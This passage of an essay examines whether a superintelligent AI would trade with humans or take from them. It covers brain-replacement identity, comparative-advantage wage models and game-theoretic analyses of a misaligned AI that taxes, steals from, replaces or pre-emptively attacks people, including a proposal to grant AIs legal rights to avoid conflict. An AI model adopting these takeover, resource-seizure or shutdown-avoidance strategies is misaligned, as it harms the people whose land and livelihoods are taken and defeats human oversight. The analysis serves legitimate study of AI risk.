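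The Jake case is a very strong argument against copying, since destroying the original during the scan would only hide the problem. It doesn't settle what happens in gradual replacement, where there is never a second Jake and the pattern stays in one head throughout.

Chalmers considers gradual replacement of the brain the safest route and argues that the person would survive it. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace one neuron at a time with a chip that responds to its neighbours exactly as the neuron did. The patient's behaviour never changes, so at every stage he reports that he feels normal. If he lost consciousness along the way, either it vanished with a single neuron, or it faded while he sincerely denied that anything was happening. Chalmers finds it more plausible that the patient stays conscious throughout. The small size of each step also supports survival. If surgeons replace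 1% of the brain each month, the patient seems to be the same person as he was a month earlier, which suggests that he is still that person after a hundred months, when the whole brain is artificial.

Schneider is not sure that chips can support consciousness. If they can't, the patient would eventually behave normally but experience nothing. She accepts that a few chips would do no great harm, but TNW (2019) quotes her as saying that any limit, whether 15% of the brain or 75%, seems arbitrary. Her remark counts against claims to know where the person ends, but it doesn't show that the person never ends. A man who loses one hair at a time eventually goes bald, although no single hair makes the difference.

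*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* finds a tension in wanting to survive this way. People who think replacement would preserve them usually assume that a person is just certain psychological or physical patterns, while people who want to be there afterwards usually assume that survival is a further fact beyond those patterns. The paper argues, following the philosopher Derek Parfit, that one's own survival really matters only on the further-fact view. So the theory that lets a person survive merging also removes the usual reason for wanting to merge. Someone could still hope for a successor with their memories and values, much as parents hope for their children, but this is different from hoping to live on themselves.

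Even a person who survived would compete with minds that never had to resemble a human brain. A faithful copy of a brain running ten thousand times faster would still hold only four or five items in mind at once. The person could redesign it to remove that limit, and then others, but would have to ask Schneider's question again after every change.

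## Would a superintelligence still gain from trading with humans?

People who never merge with an AI could still live alongside one if they had something to sell it. In 1817 the economist David Ricardo showed that trade can benefit both sides even when one does everything better. In his example, Portugal makes both wine and cloth with less labour than England does, yet both countries get more if each specialises and they trade.

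### Ricardo's result with an AI

Suppose an AI can make 1,000 designs or clean 100 rooms in an hour, while a human can make one design or clean one room. The AI is faster at both jobs, so it has an absolute advantage in both. But to clean one room, the AI gives up ten designs it could have made in that time, while the human gives up only one. Economists call what each gives up the opportunity cost. The human's opportunity cost of cleaning is lower, so the human has the comparative advantage in it.

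Now the human offers to clean a room for five designs. He gets five designs for an hour's work, in which he could have made only one himself. The AI spends 18 seconds making the designs instead of 36 seconds cleaning the room. Both would also gain if they traded the cleaning for any other number of designs between one and ten.

The price will be near ten designs per room if many AIs compete for human cleaners while still doing most of the cleaning themselves. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo explains that when a large economy trades with a small one, the large one makes both goods and its own costs set the price. The human gets ten designs for each room he cleans, which is the whole gain from the trade. A single AI with no rivals could offer him barely more than one design per room.

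The result holds even if the gap in ability is bigger. If the AI made a billion designs an hour, the human would still have the comparative advantage in cleaning. The gains from trade disappear only if the AI is better by exactly the same factor at both jobs.

### The ceiling on pay

Ricardo compared trading with not trading, so people could gain from trade and still not earn enough to live on. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that some human work can stay valuable while wages collapse and most of the gains go to the owners of capital.

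Money makes the problem easier to see. Anyone who wants a clean room can hire a human for an hour or an AI for a hundredth of an hour. The human therefore can't charge more than a hundredth of the price of an AI-hour. If an AI-hour costs $10,000, he can earn up to $100 an hour. If it costs $10, he can earn at most ten cents. With several jobs to choose from, he does best where the AI's lead over him is smallest, so

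highest hourly pay = price of an AI-hour ÷ the AI's smallest lead at any job that buyers want done.

| Price of an AI-hour | Smallest lead is 10 times | Smallest lead is 100 times | Smallest lead is 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $1,000 | $100 | $1 |
| $1,000 | $100 | $10 | 10 cents |
| $100 | $10 | $1 | 1 cent |
| $10 | $1 | 10 cents | 0.1 cents |

The formula assumes that buyers care only about the result. A hotel guest who prefers a human cleaner might pay more.

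Subsistence cost is the cost of the food, energy, land and care needed to keep a person alive. The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day. At ten cents an hour, the cleaner would earn 80 cents in an eight-hour day. They would earn $3 only if an AI-hour cost at least $37.50.

Cheap AI would also make many of the things he buys cheaper. His eight hours of cleaning replace 4.8 minutes of the AI's work, whatever those minutes cost. If AIs could do all the farming, building and nursing that one person needs each day in less than 4.8 minutes, his pay would cover that labour even if AI became almost free. But he also needs land and energy, which AIs can use too. Whether he can live on his pay therefore depends largely on the price of an AI-hour relative to land and energy, as does much of the argument about comparative advantage.

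### The case for well-paid human work

The economics blogger Noah Smith is the best-known optimist. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), he notes that everyone has a comparative advantage at something, even someone who is worse than everybody else at everything. He accepts that AI may one day beat people at every task but still thinks most people could have good jobs.

His reason is that computing power will always be limited. In an example from Smith's 2026 repost of the essay, a unit of computing creates $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor creates $200. The AI is five times as good a doctor as the human, but using it as one would give up $1,000 of value, so it should do the engineering and leave the patient to the human.

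The example works because there is only one unit of computing. If a clinic could buy a second unit for $50, it could have the AI doctor as well as the AI engineer. Even if five of the human's appointments were worth as much as one of the AI's, the clinic would pay her at most $10 for each.

Smith argues that the opportunity cost of AI can never fall to zero, however cheap computing gets, because more AI makes society richer, a richer society wants more done, and the extra demand raises the value of AI's best uses. This is true, but a wage can be above zero and still be far too low to live on. If firms can keep adding units of computing power at $50 each, competition will hold the price near $50, however much the best unit earns. Wages will stay high only if something stops firms from adding computing power even when doing so would be profitable.

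Smith thinks a shortage of chips might hold back AI without making people more expensive to keep alive, since human workers don't use chips. He cites Rock's Law, an observation that the cost of a chip plant doubles about every four years. Energy prices have not risen like that, so he infers that bottlenecks other than energy make chips expensive. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* makes a similar point, that humans are short of time while AIs are short of computing power.

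He worries more about energy and land, because people need them too. In the repost, he explains that he never meant to guarantee good jobs, and that the real danger is AI leaving people too little land and energy. He wants some legal limit on data centres to prevent this. His argument is sound with such a limit, but much of people's pay would then depend on the law.

*AGI will not make labor worthless*, by the economist Maxwell Tabarrok (2025), relies more on history. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that can do any work a human can. Tabarrok points out that workers have received 50% to 60% of total income for at least 200 years, although machines have taken over almost every task people did in 1800. Automation made goods cheaper, people spent the savings on other things, and producing those things required workers. He adds that ordinary workers' pay has risen even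 though cities, trade and population growth have made them compete with millions of people who are better at any job.

Highly skilled people, however, need about as much food and housing as anyone else, and nobody can copy them. A commenter on Tabarrok's follow-up, *What about the horses*, estimates that it takes 20 years and about $300,000 to produce a new human worker, and about 20 minutes to start a new AI one. If every highly skilled person in history could have made a thousand adult copies of themselves within hours, wages in the past might have been very different.

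Tabarrok's follow-up adds that humans and AIs are imperfect substitutes. An AI would be a perfect substitute only if it were better than people by the same factor at every job, doing the work of ten programmers, ten mechanics or ten piano teachers. University graduates and other workers are imperfect substitutes for each other, and AIs differ from people much more than graduates differ from other workers. He is probably right, but the AI in the room example is 1,000 times better at one job and 100 times better at the other, so it is also an imperfect substitute, and the human may still earn only ten cents. Tabarrok concedes that the price of what people make could fall faster than their output rises. He relies on other forces to prevent this, mainly demand for human services from rich owners of AI and better tools for workers.

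Séb Krier of Google DeepMind has built an online tool that lets users see how people and far more capable AIs would divide up work. According to Dillon, in *On comparative advantage and AGI*, the tool shows that people would still have useful work to do, but Krier acknowledges that this isn't enough to ensure that they flourish. Dillon agrees, and points out that about 20% of people in Africa are undernourished today even though they also have a comparative advantage.

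### Two models in which wages fall behind

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, starts from a standard equation for an economy's output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b

Here *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, and *A* is the level of technology. In a competitive market, workers earn what one more worker would add to output, which is a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b. Because *a* is less than 1, adding labour lowers the wage unless *A* or *K* grows too.

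If AIs can do everything that workers do, building AIs amounts to adding labour. With a labour exponent *a* of 0.6 and a capital exponent *b* of 0.4, if AIs multiply the workforce by 1,000 while the number of factories stays the same, the wage falls to about 6% of what it was. If factories also multiply by 1,000, the wage recovers completely. But some inputs, such as land, can't be multiplied. If a fixed supply of land has an exponent of 0.1 and *b* is lowered to 0.3, a 1,000-fold increase in both labour and capital halves the wage, unless technology doubles.

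Barnett thinks technology might well keep up for years, but not forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10^129, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He estimates a roughly one in three chance that human wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. The argument about physical limits hardly applies to the next 20 years, so the 20-year estimate rests mostly on his judgement about how fast AIs, factories and technology will grow.

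He also explains why wages wouldn't stop falling at subsistence. In an economy with only human workers, pay below that level eventually causes deaths, which make labour scarce and push pay back up. If AIs can fill the vacancies, the lowest sustainable wage is the cost of running an AI.

Restrepo reaches a similar ceiling without choosing a particular equation for output. In his model, every kind of work takes some finite amount of computing to replicate. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with energy and food. The rest is supplementary, and he suggests the arts and hospitality as examples. Once there is enough computing, the economy automates all the bottlenecks. Human pay then converges to

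wage = value of a unit of computing × units needed to replicate the person's work

where the person does whatever work would take the most computing to replicate. This is the ceiling from the room example, with computing in place of AI-hours. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but they earn even less than the ceiling for it, because otherwise it would pay somebody to automate it.

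Judging by Restrepo's numbers, the timing of human-level AI seems to matter a great deal. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21, enough to stand in for between 1,000 and 100,000 people. The estimate for computers dates from 2023 and the total has grown a lot since, while an AI might need far more or less computing than a brain. Still, if human-level AI arrived when computing was this scarce, Smith would have a strong case for a while. Restrepo allows for computing to reach 10^54 operations a second in the long run. All the brains alive today would then amount to less than one part in 10^26 of the total, and workers' share of income would be practically zero.

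People could still live well on a tiny share of an enormous economy. Restrepo argues that average wages would be higher than before AGI. People could always set up a zone without AI and earn their old wages there, so the wider economy would have to pay them at least as much. But he notes that this works only if computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If land or energy is also scarce, the zone has to outbid the AIs for it.

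Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the benefit to workers "much less assured" in *Discussion*, their response to Restrepo. They say rare minerals may limit growth, and the owners of AI might become powerful enough to pay people less than their work is worth. They also expect the change to take longer than Restrepo's model suggests. They cite an analysis of tasks that computers can already do, such as visual inspection, which found that hiring people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. That is good news for workers in the near future, but the analysis covers existing computer vision, not an AI that could redesign the process.

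### When the buyer is a superintelligence

Most of this debate is about human-level AI that people own. Tabarrok says his argument from comparative advantage applies to "human level AGIs". The AGI that Restrepo describes may need more computing power than a task is worth, and he distinguishes it from superintelligence in a footnote. Smith imagines an AI that is better at everything, but he assumes its profits go to humans and worries that human ownership could end.

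Low wages are much less worrying if people own assets. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse while most people become far better off, because people also receive income from investments and other sources. The essay appeared on the website of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work and therefore has an interest in predicting a good outcome. The argument holds as long as people have investments and can keep them, or someone shares the proceeds with them.

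People are also the customers in these models. Thompson and colleagues doubt that computers could replace athletes, because spectators care about human struggle. Tabarrok expects rich people to keep paying for handmade luxuries. A superintelligence with its own goals wouldn't share these tastes unless somebody had given them to it. If it wants solar panels and chips, it has no use for a clean hotel room or a tennis match. The jobs that look safest when humans are the customers may be worth nothing to it, and it has the most reason to automate the jobs it does value, such as making chips.

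In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky accepts Ricardo's result and works through an example with two countries that make hot dogs and buns. Trade saves the more productive country one hour of work in 26 and the other country five hours in 50. He objects that the arithmetic assumes "everyone's labor just ontologically goes on existing". The example takes the workers' existence as given and ignores other uses for their food, which a superintelligence would consider. If a human's work is worth less to it than the land and energy that keep the human alive, it does better without the human, even though trading with the human would be better than leaving them idle.

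Another commenter on *What about the horses* imagines an AI that runs on 10 watts and is twice as good as the best economists and 1,000 times as good as the best programmers. Humans would have a comparative advantage in economics, but the power a human body uses, about 100 watts, could run ten of these AIs, which could do the work of twenty of the best economists.

Even this comparison is too favorable to humans, because they run on food rather than electricity. Crops store at most about 1% of the sunlight that falls on them, so 100 watts of food takes at least 10,000 watts of sunlight. Solar panels on the same field would turn about a fifth of that sunlight into 2,000 watts of electricity, enough for 200 of the imagined 10-watt AIs. But nobody has built a 10-watt AI that matches the best economists. A leading AI chip draws around 1,000 watts, so the field would power about two of them. For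 now, people do many jobs on remarkably little energy, an advantage that lasts only until hardware or software improves enough.

Smith and Yudkowsky therefore disagree less about economics than they first appear to. Both think people would be in trouble if AIs could compete freely for the resources that people live on. Smith expects governments to prevent that, and they probably could if humans still controlled the AIs. Yudkowsky is writing about superintelligences that don't care about people and that no government controls. Governments would find it hard to enforce a legal limit on data centres against such AIs.

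### Transaction costs and the ants

Any trade also has transaction costs, the time and other resources spent arranging, explaining, checking and enforcing the deal. In the room example, an hour of human cleaning saves the AI at most 36 seconds. If hiring the cleaner and inspecting the room take more than 36 seconds of its time, the AI should clean the room itself. If the AI could clean 10,000 rooms an hour, the same hour of human work would save it at most 0.36 seconds.

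Mistakes can use up the saving just as easily. If one room in a thousand takes the AI ten hours to fix, that adds an average of 36 seconds per room, which cancels the gain even if the human works for free.

A capable AI could make some of these costs very small. It could hire people through a simple program that costs almost nothing to run, and send the same instructions to a million people at once. Mistakes would be harder to eliminate, because people would still get tired and misread instructions.

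People who expect a superintelligence to ignore us often say that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), a researcher who studies the future of AI, replies that ants could do plenty of useful work for us, such as clearing pipes, chasing off other insects or carrying glue into cracks. She argues that we don't trade with them because we can't tell them what we want or what we would give them in return. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise for five minutes.

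Grace's main example is sweeping a small cafeteria. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, and she allows $5 to tempt them away from foraging. Meat ants take weeks to strip a carcass, and if a colony needs three weeks for a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, it moves about 70 grams a day. She guesses that the cafeteria floor collects less than 50 grams of crumbs a day, so the ants could clear them. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour, so she concludes that the ants would probably be cheaper.

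The estimate is rough. It leaves out the cost of keeping a million ants away from the food, and it compares the ants only with a human cleaner. A $300 robot vacuum that lasts three years costs about 27 cents a day. Even if the ants could communicate well enough to be hired, the cafeteria wouldn't pay $5 for them when it could use the vacuum for less.

Grace is right that people differ from ants in that an AI can talk to us, and we can understand an offer and remember it. She adds that a deal needs few shared concepts, since "go over there and we won't kill you" would help both sides. The comparison with ants is therefore a poor argument that trade with a superintelligence is impossible.

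This gives only limited comfort, because ants can do many things that we can't, whereas AIs may eventually do everything that we can. She concedes that at some point we will be less useful to AIs than ants would be to us if we could talk to them. She expects people to keep some niche uses for a while, and notes that an AI could become very powerful before it could do everything. Trade looks quite likely during that period, because the AI would have both the means to pay and a reason to. Once it could do the remaining jobs cheaply, people might have little to offer except not interfering with it.

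### What happened to the horses

Horses also had a comparative advantage over engines. The number of horses in the United States peaked at about 21 million around 1915. According to *Learning more from horse employment history*, it had fallen by 70% by 1950 and by 85%, to roughly 3 million, by 1960. Dillon cites figures showing that the horse population has fallen by 40% worldwide since 1890, and by 90% in Europe.

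Before that, horses had survived one invention after another. Canals let a horse pull about 50 times as much weight as it could on a road, but cheaper transport led people to ship more goods. The railway between Liverpool and Manchester cut the daily coaches on that route from 29 to one in about three years. But horses still carried goods to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. An economist in 1900 could have used Tabarrok's argument from history to conclude that horses would stay in demand.

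*Learning more from horse employment history* uses an example to show why comparative advantage didn't keep horses employed. In a day, a horse can plough one acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile). A tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. To plough an acre, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of hauling and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse should plough. That frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. If hauling earns ten cents a ton-mile, the farmer makes an extra dollar a day. If the horse costs more than that to keep, the farmer is better off without it.

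Tractors also made horses cheaper to feed. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but the savings weren't enough. In the comments, the essay's author suggests the horse's other costs, such as shelter, vets and the farmer's time, didn't fall in the same way. The author admits this weakens the comparison, because AI might cut the cost of nearly everything a person needs. Land and energy are again the likely exceptions.

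American farms switched from horses to tractors slowly. In 1940, most still had horses or mules and no tractor, and only 5% had a tractor and no horses or mules. Many farmers kept their old animals, and the population shrank largely because few people bred new ones. Most horses did not go to the glue factory, though people often imagine they did. Federally inspected plants slaughtered about 6% of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940.

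The comparison between horses and humans fails in several ways. One is that people can use new tools, whereas horses couldn't drive tractors. Tabarrok expects better tools to raise people's pay, and they may for a long time, but a tool helps a worker keep a job only if the AI can't use it better. *Learning more from horse employment history* presents a simple model in which tools for people improve by 1% or 2% a year, full automation improves by more than 10%, and human work eventually becomes obsolete.

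Horses weren't customers either, so when farmers saved money by switching to tractors, they spent it on things people wanted and hardly any of it on work for horses. People who own AIs can spend their profits on each other's services, and people who vote can tax the owners. Both are large advantages over horses, but they depend on humans staying in charge of the money and the government.

The most important difference between horses and people is that horses were owned. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues that Ricardo's result never applied to horses, because they couldn't refuse a bad deal and leave. Ricardo's countries could, so neither would accept a trade that left it worse off. People who own themselves and enough farmland can also refuse. If an AI offers them ten cents an hour, they can turn it down, grow their own food and trade with their neighbours as before.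 The offer would harm them only if they could no longer do that, for instance because the AI had taken their land.

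## When would it trade with humans rather than take from them?

People can turn down a bad offer from an AI only if the AI accepts their refusal. An AI strong enough to take what it wants will trade only when it gains more by trading than by taking.

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson (not the Thompson who replied to Restrepo) compares trading with taking in a series of games. His superintelligence is misaligned and gives human welfare no weight. It needs zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. Thompson weakens the people's position from one game to the next, and argues that even in the last game the AI need not take everything.

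### Punishment and escape

Thompson starts with a case where people are still strong enough to punish the AI, for example by fining it or cutting its electricity. The AI can buy zinc from them or steal it. If it steals, they can either let the theft go or take the zinc back and punish the AI. The AI gains more from an unpunished theft than from trade, but punishment would leave it worse off than trade. People punish the theft only if they would lose less by punishing it than by letting it go. The AI can work this out in advance, so it trades if it expects punishment and steals otherwise.

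If people would lose 20 by punishing the AI, they will punish a theft of 50 but not a theft of 10. Thompson accepts this, since societies also put up with some crime when stopping it would cost too much. But an AI that understood the rule could steal 10 at a time. To stop it, people would have to punish a theft that wasn't worth punishing by itself, to prevent the next hundred.

Punishment can work while the AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, possibly for years. Thompson then supposes that the AI has become too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, each controlling its own territory. People can move between territories, so if the local AI takes all their zinc, some of them leave for a rival that takes less. The local AI may therefore do better to take a little at a time, so that they stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft".

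The AI never buys zinc in this game, because it always gains more by skimming. Even this limited protection fails if the AIs collude, or if people can't take their productive capacity with them. Engineers can leave with their skills and perhaps some machines, but not with a mine or a farm, so an AI that values the land more than the workers loses little when they leave.

### Taxing or stealing

In the next game, a single AI rules everywhere and nobody can leave. Thompson borrows an argument from the economist Mancur Olson, who held that a ruler who securely controls a territory has an "encompassing interest" in what its people produce. If the ruler takes everything, people stop making more than they need and there is little to take the next year, whereas a moderate tax leaves them a reason to keep working.

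Let *S* be what the AI gains by stealing everything now, *s* what it can steal in each later period from people who have given up producing much, and *T* what it can collect in tax each period. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be how much it values a gain in the next period compared with the same gain now. Taxing for ever is worth

T + dT + d²T + … = T / (1 − d)

and stealing is worth

S + ds / (1 − d)

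Multiplying both by (1 − d) shows that taxing is at least as good when T ≥ (1 − d)S + ds, which rearranges to

d(S − s) ≥ S − T

The right-hand side is the extra amount the AI gets now by stealing instead of taxing. The left-hand side is the fall in what it can steal later, discounted by one period.

With *S* at 100, *T* at 30 and *s* at 5, the AI taxes if *d* is at least 70/95, or about 0.74. If *d* is 0.9, taxing is worth 300 and stealing 145. If *d* is 0.5, taxing is worth 60 and stealing 105.

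Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough to tax humans rather than steal from them, because it can keep backups and has no natural lifespan, so most of its existence lies in the future. But if it thinks a rival has a 30% chance of displacing it each year, next year's tax is worth at most 70% as much to it as this year's, and it does better to steal.

An AI that can invest what it steals also has a reason to steal sooner. If it can grow its stock of machines by 36% a year, 100 units now become 136 next year, so a unit received next year is worth less than 0.74 units now. Machines that build more machines might grow much faster than that. The AI might still prefer to tax humans if its tax revenue grew at a similar rate, but human output would then have to grow about as fast as the AI's own industry.

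Thompson uses this game to warn designers about AIs that care only about the near future. Some researchers want to build such AIs, hoping they would have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. But if one became powerful anyway, its impatience would lead it to steal everything it could reach. A patient AI might even fix its tax rate in advance, because people who trust the limit will invest and produce more.

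He applies the same reasoning to slavery, and expects a patient owner to provide enslaved people with food, healthcare and education to the extent that these raise output. This reasoning gives the AI no reason to look after anyone whose future output is worth less than the cost of supporting them, such as most people who are very old or severely ill.

### Leaving nothing to steal

In Thompson's bleakest game, the AI gets only one chance to take from people, so it has no future tax revenue to protect. People move first. If they produce a large surplus, the AI steals it. If they produce only what they need, there is almost nothing to steal, and the AI can either ignore them or pay them in advance to produce more. Suppose ignoring them is worth 10 to the AI, and the zinc it could buy from them is worth 20 on delivery. It pays in advance if it values zinc delivered later at least half as much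 as zinc delivered now. People then deliver the zinc because the AI would otherwise take what little they have.

Thompson adapted this game from Peter Leeson's study of trade with bandits in west central Africa shortly before colonial rule. An advantage of the game is that it doesn't require people to organise a worldwide strike, because a farmer who expects raiders to take her surplus has her own reason not to grow one.

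The AI in this game can trade with people, steal from them or ignore them, but it can't threaten those who refuse to work. Colonial rulers in the same part of Africa made such threats. In the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium controlled from 1885 to 1908, soldiers and company agents took hostages and killed villagers to make others bring in rubber, so villagers couldn't protect themselves by producing nothing. Thompson's argument is convincing for raiders who come and go, but an AI strong enough to take everything could probably stay and enforce quotas.

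He concludes that the worst outcome requires an AI that people can't punish, can't escape and can't expect to be patient. This is reassuring only if what humans produce remains valuable to the AI.

### What if the AI can replace human output?

Theft is unattractive in the taxing game because *s* is low: once people stop producing zinc, nobody else produces it. In a footnote, Thompson argues from comparative advantage that human output has value.

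The AI could, however, clear people off the land and work it with machines. Thompson's model doesn't include this option, and the extension that follows is not his. Let *R* be what the AI earns each period by using the people's land and materials itself, after subtracting the cost of the machines and any other work they could have done. If *R* takes the place of *s*, the AI taxes people only if

d ≥ (S − T) / (S − R)

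The table keeps *S* at 100 and *T* at 30.

| What the AI earns without people (*R*) | Patience needed for taxing (*d*) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 15 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.93 |
| 29 | 0.99 |
| 30 or more | No value is high enough |

Once *R* reaches *T*, taking gives the AI more now and at least as much in every later period, so taking is the better choice however patient the AI is.

The tax can't exceed what people produce minus what they need to live. Suppose the people in a valley produce 50 units a year and need 20, which leaves at most 30 for the AI. Machines in the same valley would produce 35 after costs (*R*). The AI does better to replace the people, even though they produce more than the machines. Comparative advantage can protect them by lowering *R*, since the machines may be worth more elsewhere, but *R* would have to fall below 30, and Ricardo's theorem doesn't guarantee that it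 will. An AI with plenty of desert or seabed to use might not need the valley for a long time.

Suppose that replacing the people, by clearing the valley and installing machines, costs 200 once, and that the machines then earn 40 a year. An AI with a *d* below 0.74 robs the people and leaves them there. Between 0.74 and 0.93, it taxes them. Above 0.93, it pays the 200 and replaces them, because it values future earnings enough to justify the cost. The patience that Thompson relies on to protect people can therefore lead an AI to replace them.

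Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from people. He thinks it would have little reason to steal but might do enormous harm as a side effect, for instance through pollution. He thinks people might then pay it to stop, but it is hard to see what they could pay with. He leaves out an AI that wants people's land but not their work, which is the kind Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

### Giving AIs legal rights

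In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein consider an earlier stage, when AIs have some chance of defeating people but would run a serious risk by trying. They propose letting such AIs make contracts, own property and sue those who wrong them, as companies already can.

At present an AI is its maker's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals has every reason to replace it with one that shares 80%, and the police and courts would back the company. A misaligned AI that expects this has a reason to disable people first. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these payoffs:

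| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets a payoff of 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked. Threatening the AI with punishment adds little, because it already expects people to switch it off. A contract not to attack doesn't help either, because if one side broke it, there might be no court left to enforce it.

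But courts could enforce small contracts. People might let the AI use some computing power for its own purposes in return for designing a vaccine, for example. Property rights would let it keep what it earned, and the right to sue would protect it from people who tried to rob or destroy it. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than it would have gained from a successful attack.

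This total leaves out discounting, which can make any number of exchanges insufficient, although Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges. If *d* is how much each side values the next exchange compared with this one, endless trade is worth 3 / (1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. With an exchange every day, 0.9994 is equivalent to about 0.80 a year, close to the threshold in the taxing example. With one a month, it is equivalent to about 0.993 a year, which requires far more patience. The payoffs are only illustrative, but they show that the AI must expect frequent or very valuable trade.

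Even a patient AI might attack if it expected people to attack, since its payoff would be 1,000 if it fought back and zero if it didn't. People must therefore grant AIs rights in a way that convinces them that people intend to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein would do so early, while people could still dominate AIs, because giving up that advantage would make the promise to cooperate more believable.

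They also point out that war destroys resources both sides want. If a war would destroy 20% of those resources and each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40% on average from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gives them more than that. If an AI has a 95% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 2%, the AI can expect about 93% and people about 5%. A peaceful division can still be better for both, but people might have to settle for little more than 5%.

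To deter AIs from going to war, Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked. They would also deny AIs some rights, including self-improvement, reproduction and privacy, to slow the growth of AIs' power and keep track of it.

### How long would AIs have a reason to keep trading?

Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights no longer protect people who have nothing to sell. AIs might trade for the resources people own, but once AIs owned those resources, people would have to sell their labour.

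They expect people to remain better than AIs at some physical jobs for a while. For the period after that, they rely on Smith's argument that people would still be worth hiring if AIs were short of chips. But an AI short of energy would do best to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

They think a stronger AI might remove this danger, for example by inventing fusion reactors, which would leave it short of chips instead of energy. But making more chips takes energy, land and materials, so the AI would soon need more of those too. People would be safe from that competition only while something else limited chip production, such as the time it takes to build a factory.

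In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, a 2025 episode of his podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan put several objections to Salib, including that AIs will probably improve faster than people. If both sides can see that the AIs will one day win easily, people have a reason to strike before then, and the AIs have a reason to strike before people do. Trade might even help the AIs prepare.

Salib said that people should be "medium worried" about this, and agreed that a predictable end to profitable trade would lead to conflict now. He added that the United States could easily seize Guatemala's natural resources but buys its coffee instead. The United States hasn't annexed Guatemala, but trade didn't stop the CIA from helping overthrow its government in 1954, after that government had taken unused land from an American fruit company.

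Both sides must therefore believe that trade could go on indefinitely. Filan wondered, half-jokingly, whether it would be better not to investigate whether it could. The need for this belief is a serious weakness in the proposal if the AI is superintelligent, because the AI would be much better than people at predicting when it would stop needing them.

Filan also raised the problems of wages too low to live on and the effort of explaining tasks to people, and Salib agreed that either could prevent trade.

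Another difficulty is that companies might not pay to build AIs that could then leave. Salib suggested that an AI could owe its makers 15% or 20% of its revenue until investors had received a capped return. He admitted that a charge on trade would prevent some exchanges that were barely worth making.

None of this would restrain an AI that could defeat people with almost no loss to itself and had no use for their work. Salib and Goldstein write of that case, "We are dead either way." They argue that a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily be in that position, because people might still be useful to it. Rights for AIs are therefore a plausible way to make the period of mutual dependence safer, but they do little to extend it.

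### What happened between settlers and Native Americans

Thompson cites Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney's 1994 article *Raid or Trade?* among studies showing that people can cooperate without a government to enforce their agreements. The article treats relations between white settlers and Native Americans as a choice between buying land and fighting for it. Early on, settlers often stood to lose more by fighting than by buying, because Native nations could defend themselves and settlers who fought in local militias risked their own lives and farms.

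Anderson and McChesney argue that this changed as the United States built a standing army, from the Mexican War of 1846–48 onwards. Taxpayers far from the frontier now paid for much of the fighting, and professional soldiers could advance their careers by fighting. Battles became more frequent and treaties rarer. In 1871 Congress stopped making treaties with Native nations. The history fits Thompson's game of punishment, with the complication that the people who wanted the land no longer had to do or fund all the fighting themselves.

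The fur trade better supports the idea of an encompassing interest. From 1670 the Hudson's Bay Company held an English royal monopoly over a vast part of what is now Canada. It depended on Native hunters for its furs, so it had little reason to drive them out. The company paid more where French traders competed for the same furs, much as Thompson's market for theft would predict. In 1870 its territory passed to Canada, whose government wanted land for farms and a railway. Over the following years, the government confined many Native peoples to reserves. Native hunters had been essential to the fur trade, but settlers could grow wheat without them.

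The Cherokee show how little productivity helps when somebody else wants the land. By the 1820s they had farms, mills and a written constitution. White Georgians did not want to tax what the Cherokee produced, because they could farm the land themselves or force enslaved people to do it. In the replacement test's terms, *R* was higher than *T*. The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. In 1838 the US Army nevertheless began driving out some 16,000 Cherokee, and perhaps 4,000 died.

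That ruling points to a risk in Salib and Goldstein's plan. People would grant AIs rights while people still controlled the courts and the police. If AIs later became the stronger side, people's own property rights would depend entirely on AIs' willingness to respect them.

The U.S. government tried to buy the Black Hills of Dakota before seizing them. An 1868 treaty had reserved the hills for the Lakota, but an army expedition found gold there in 1874. The next year, the government offered $6 million for the land. The Lakota refused, war followed, and Congress took the hills in 1877.

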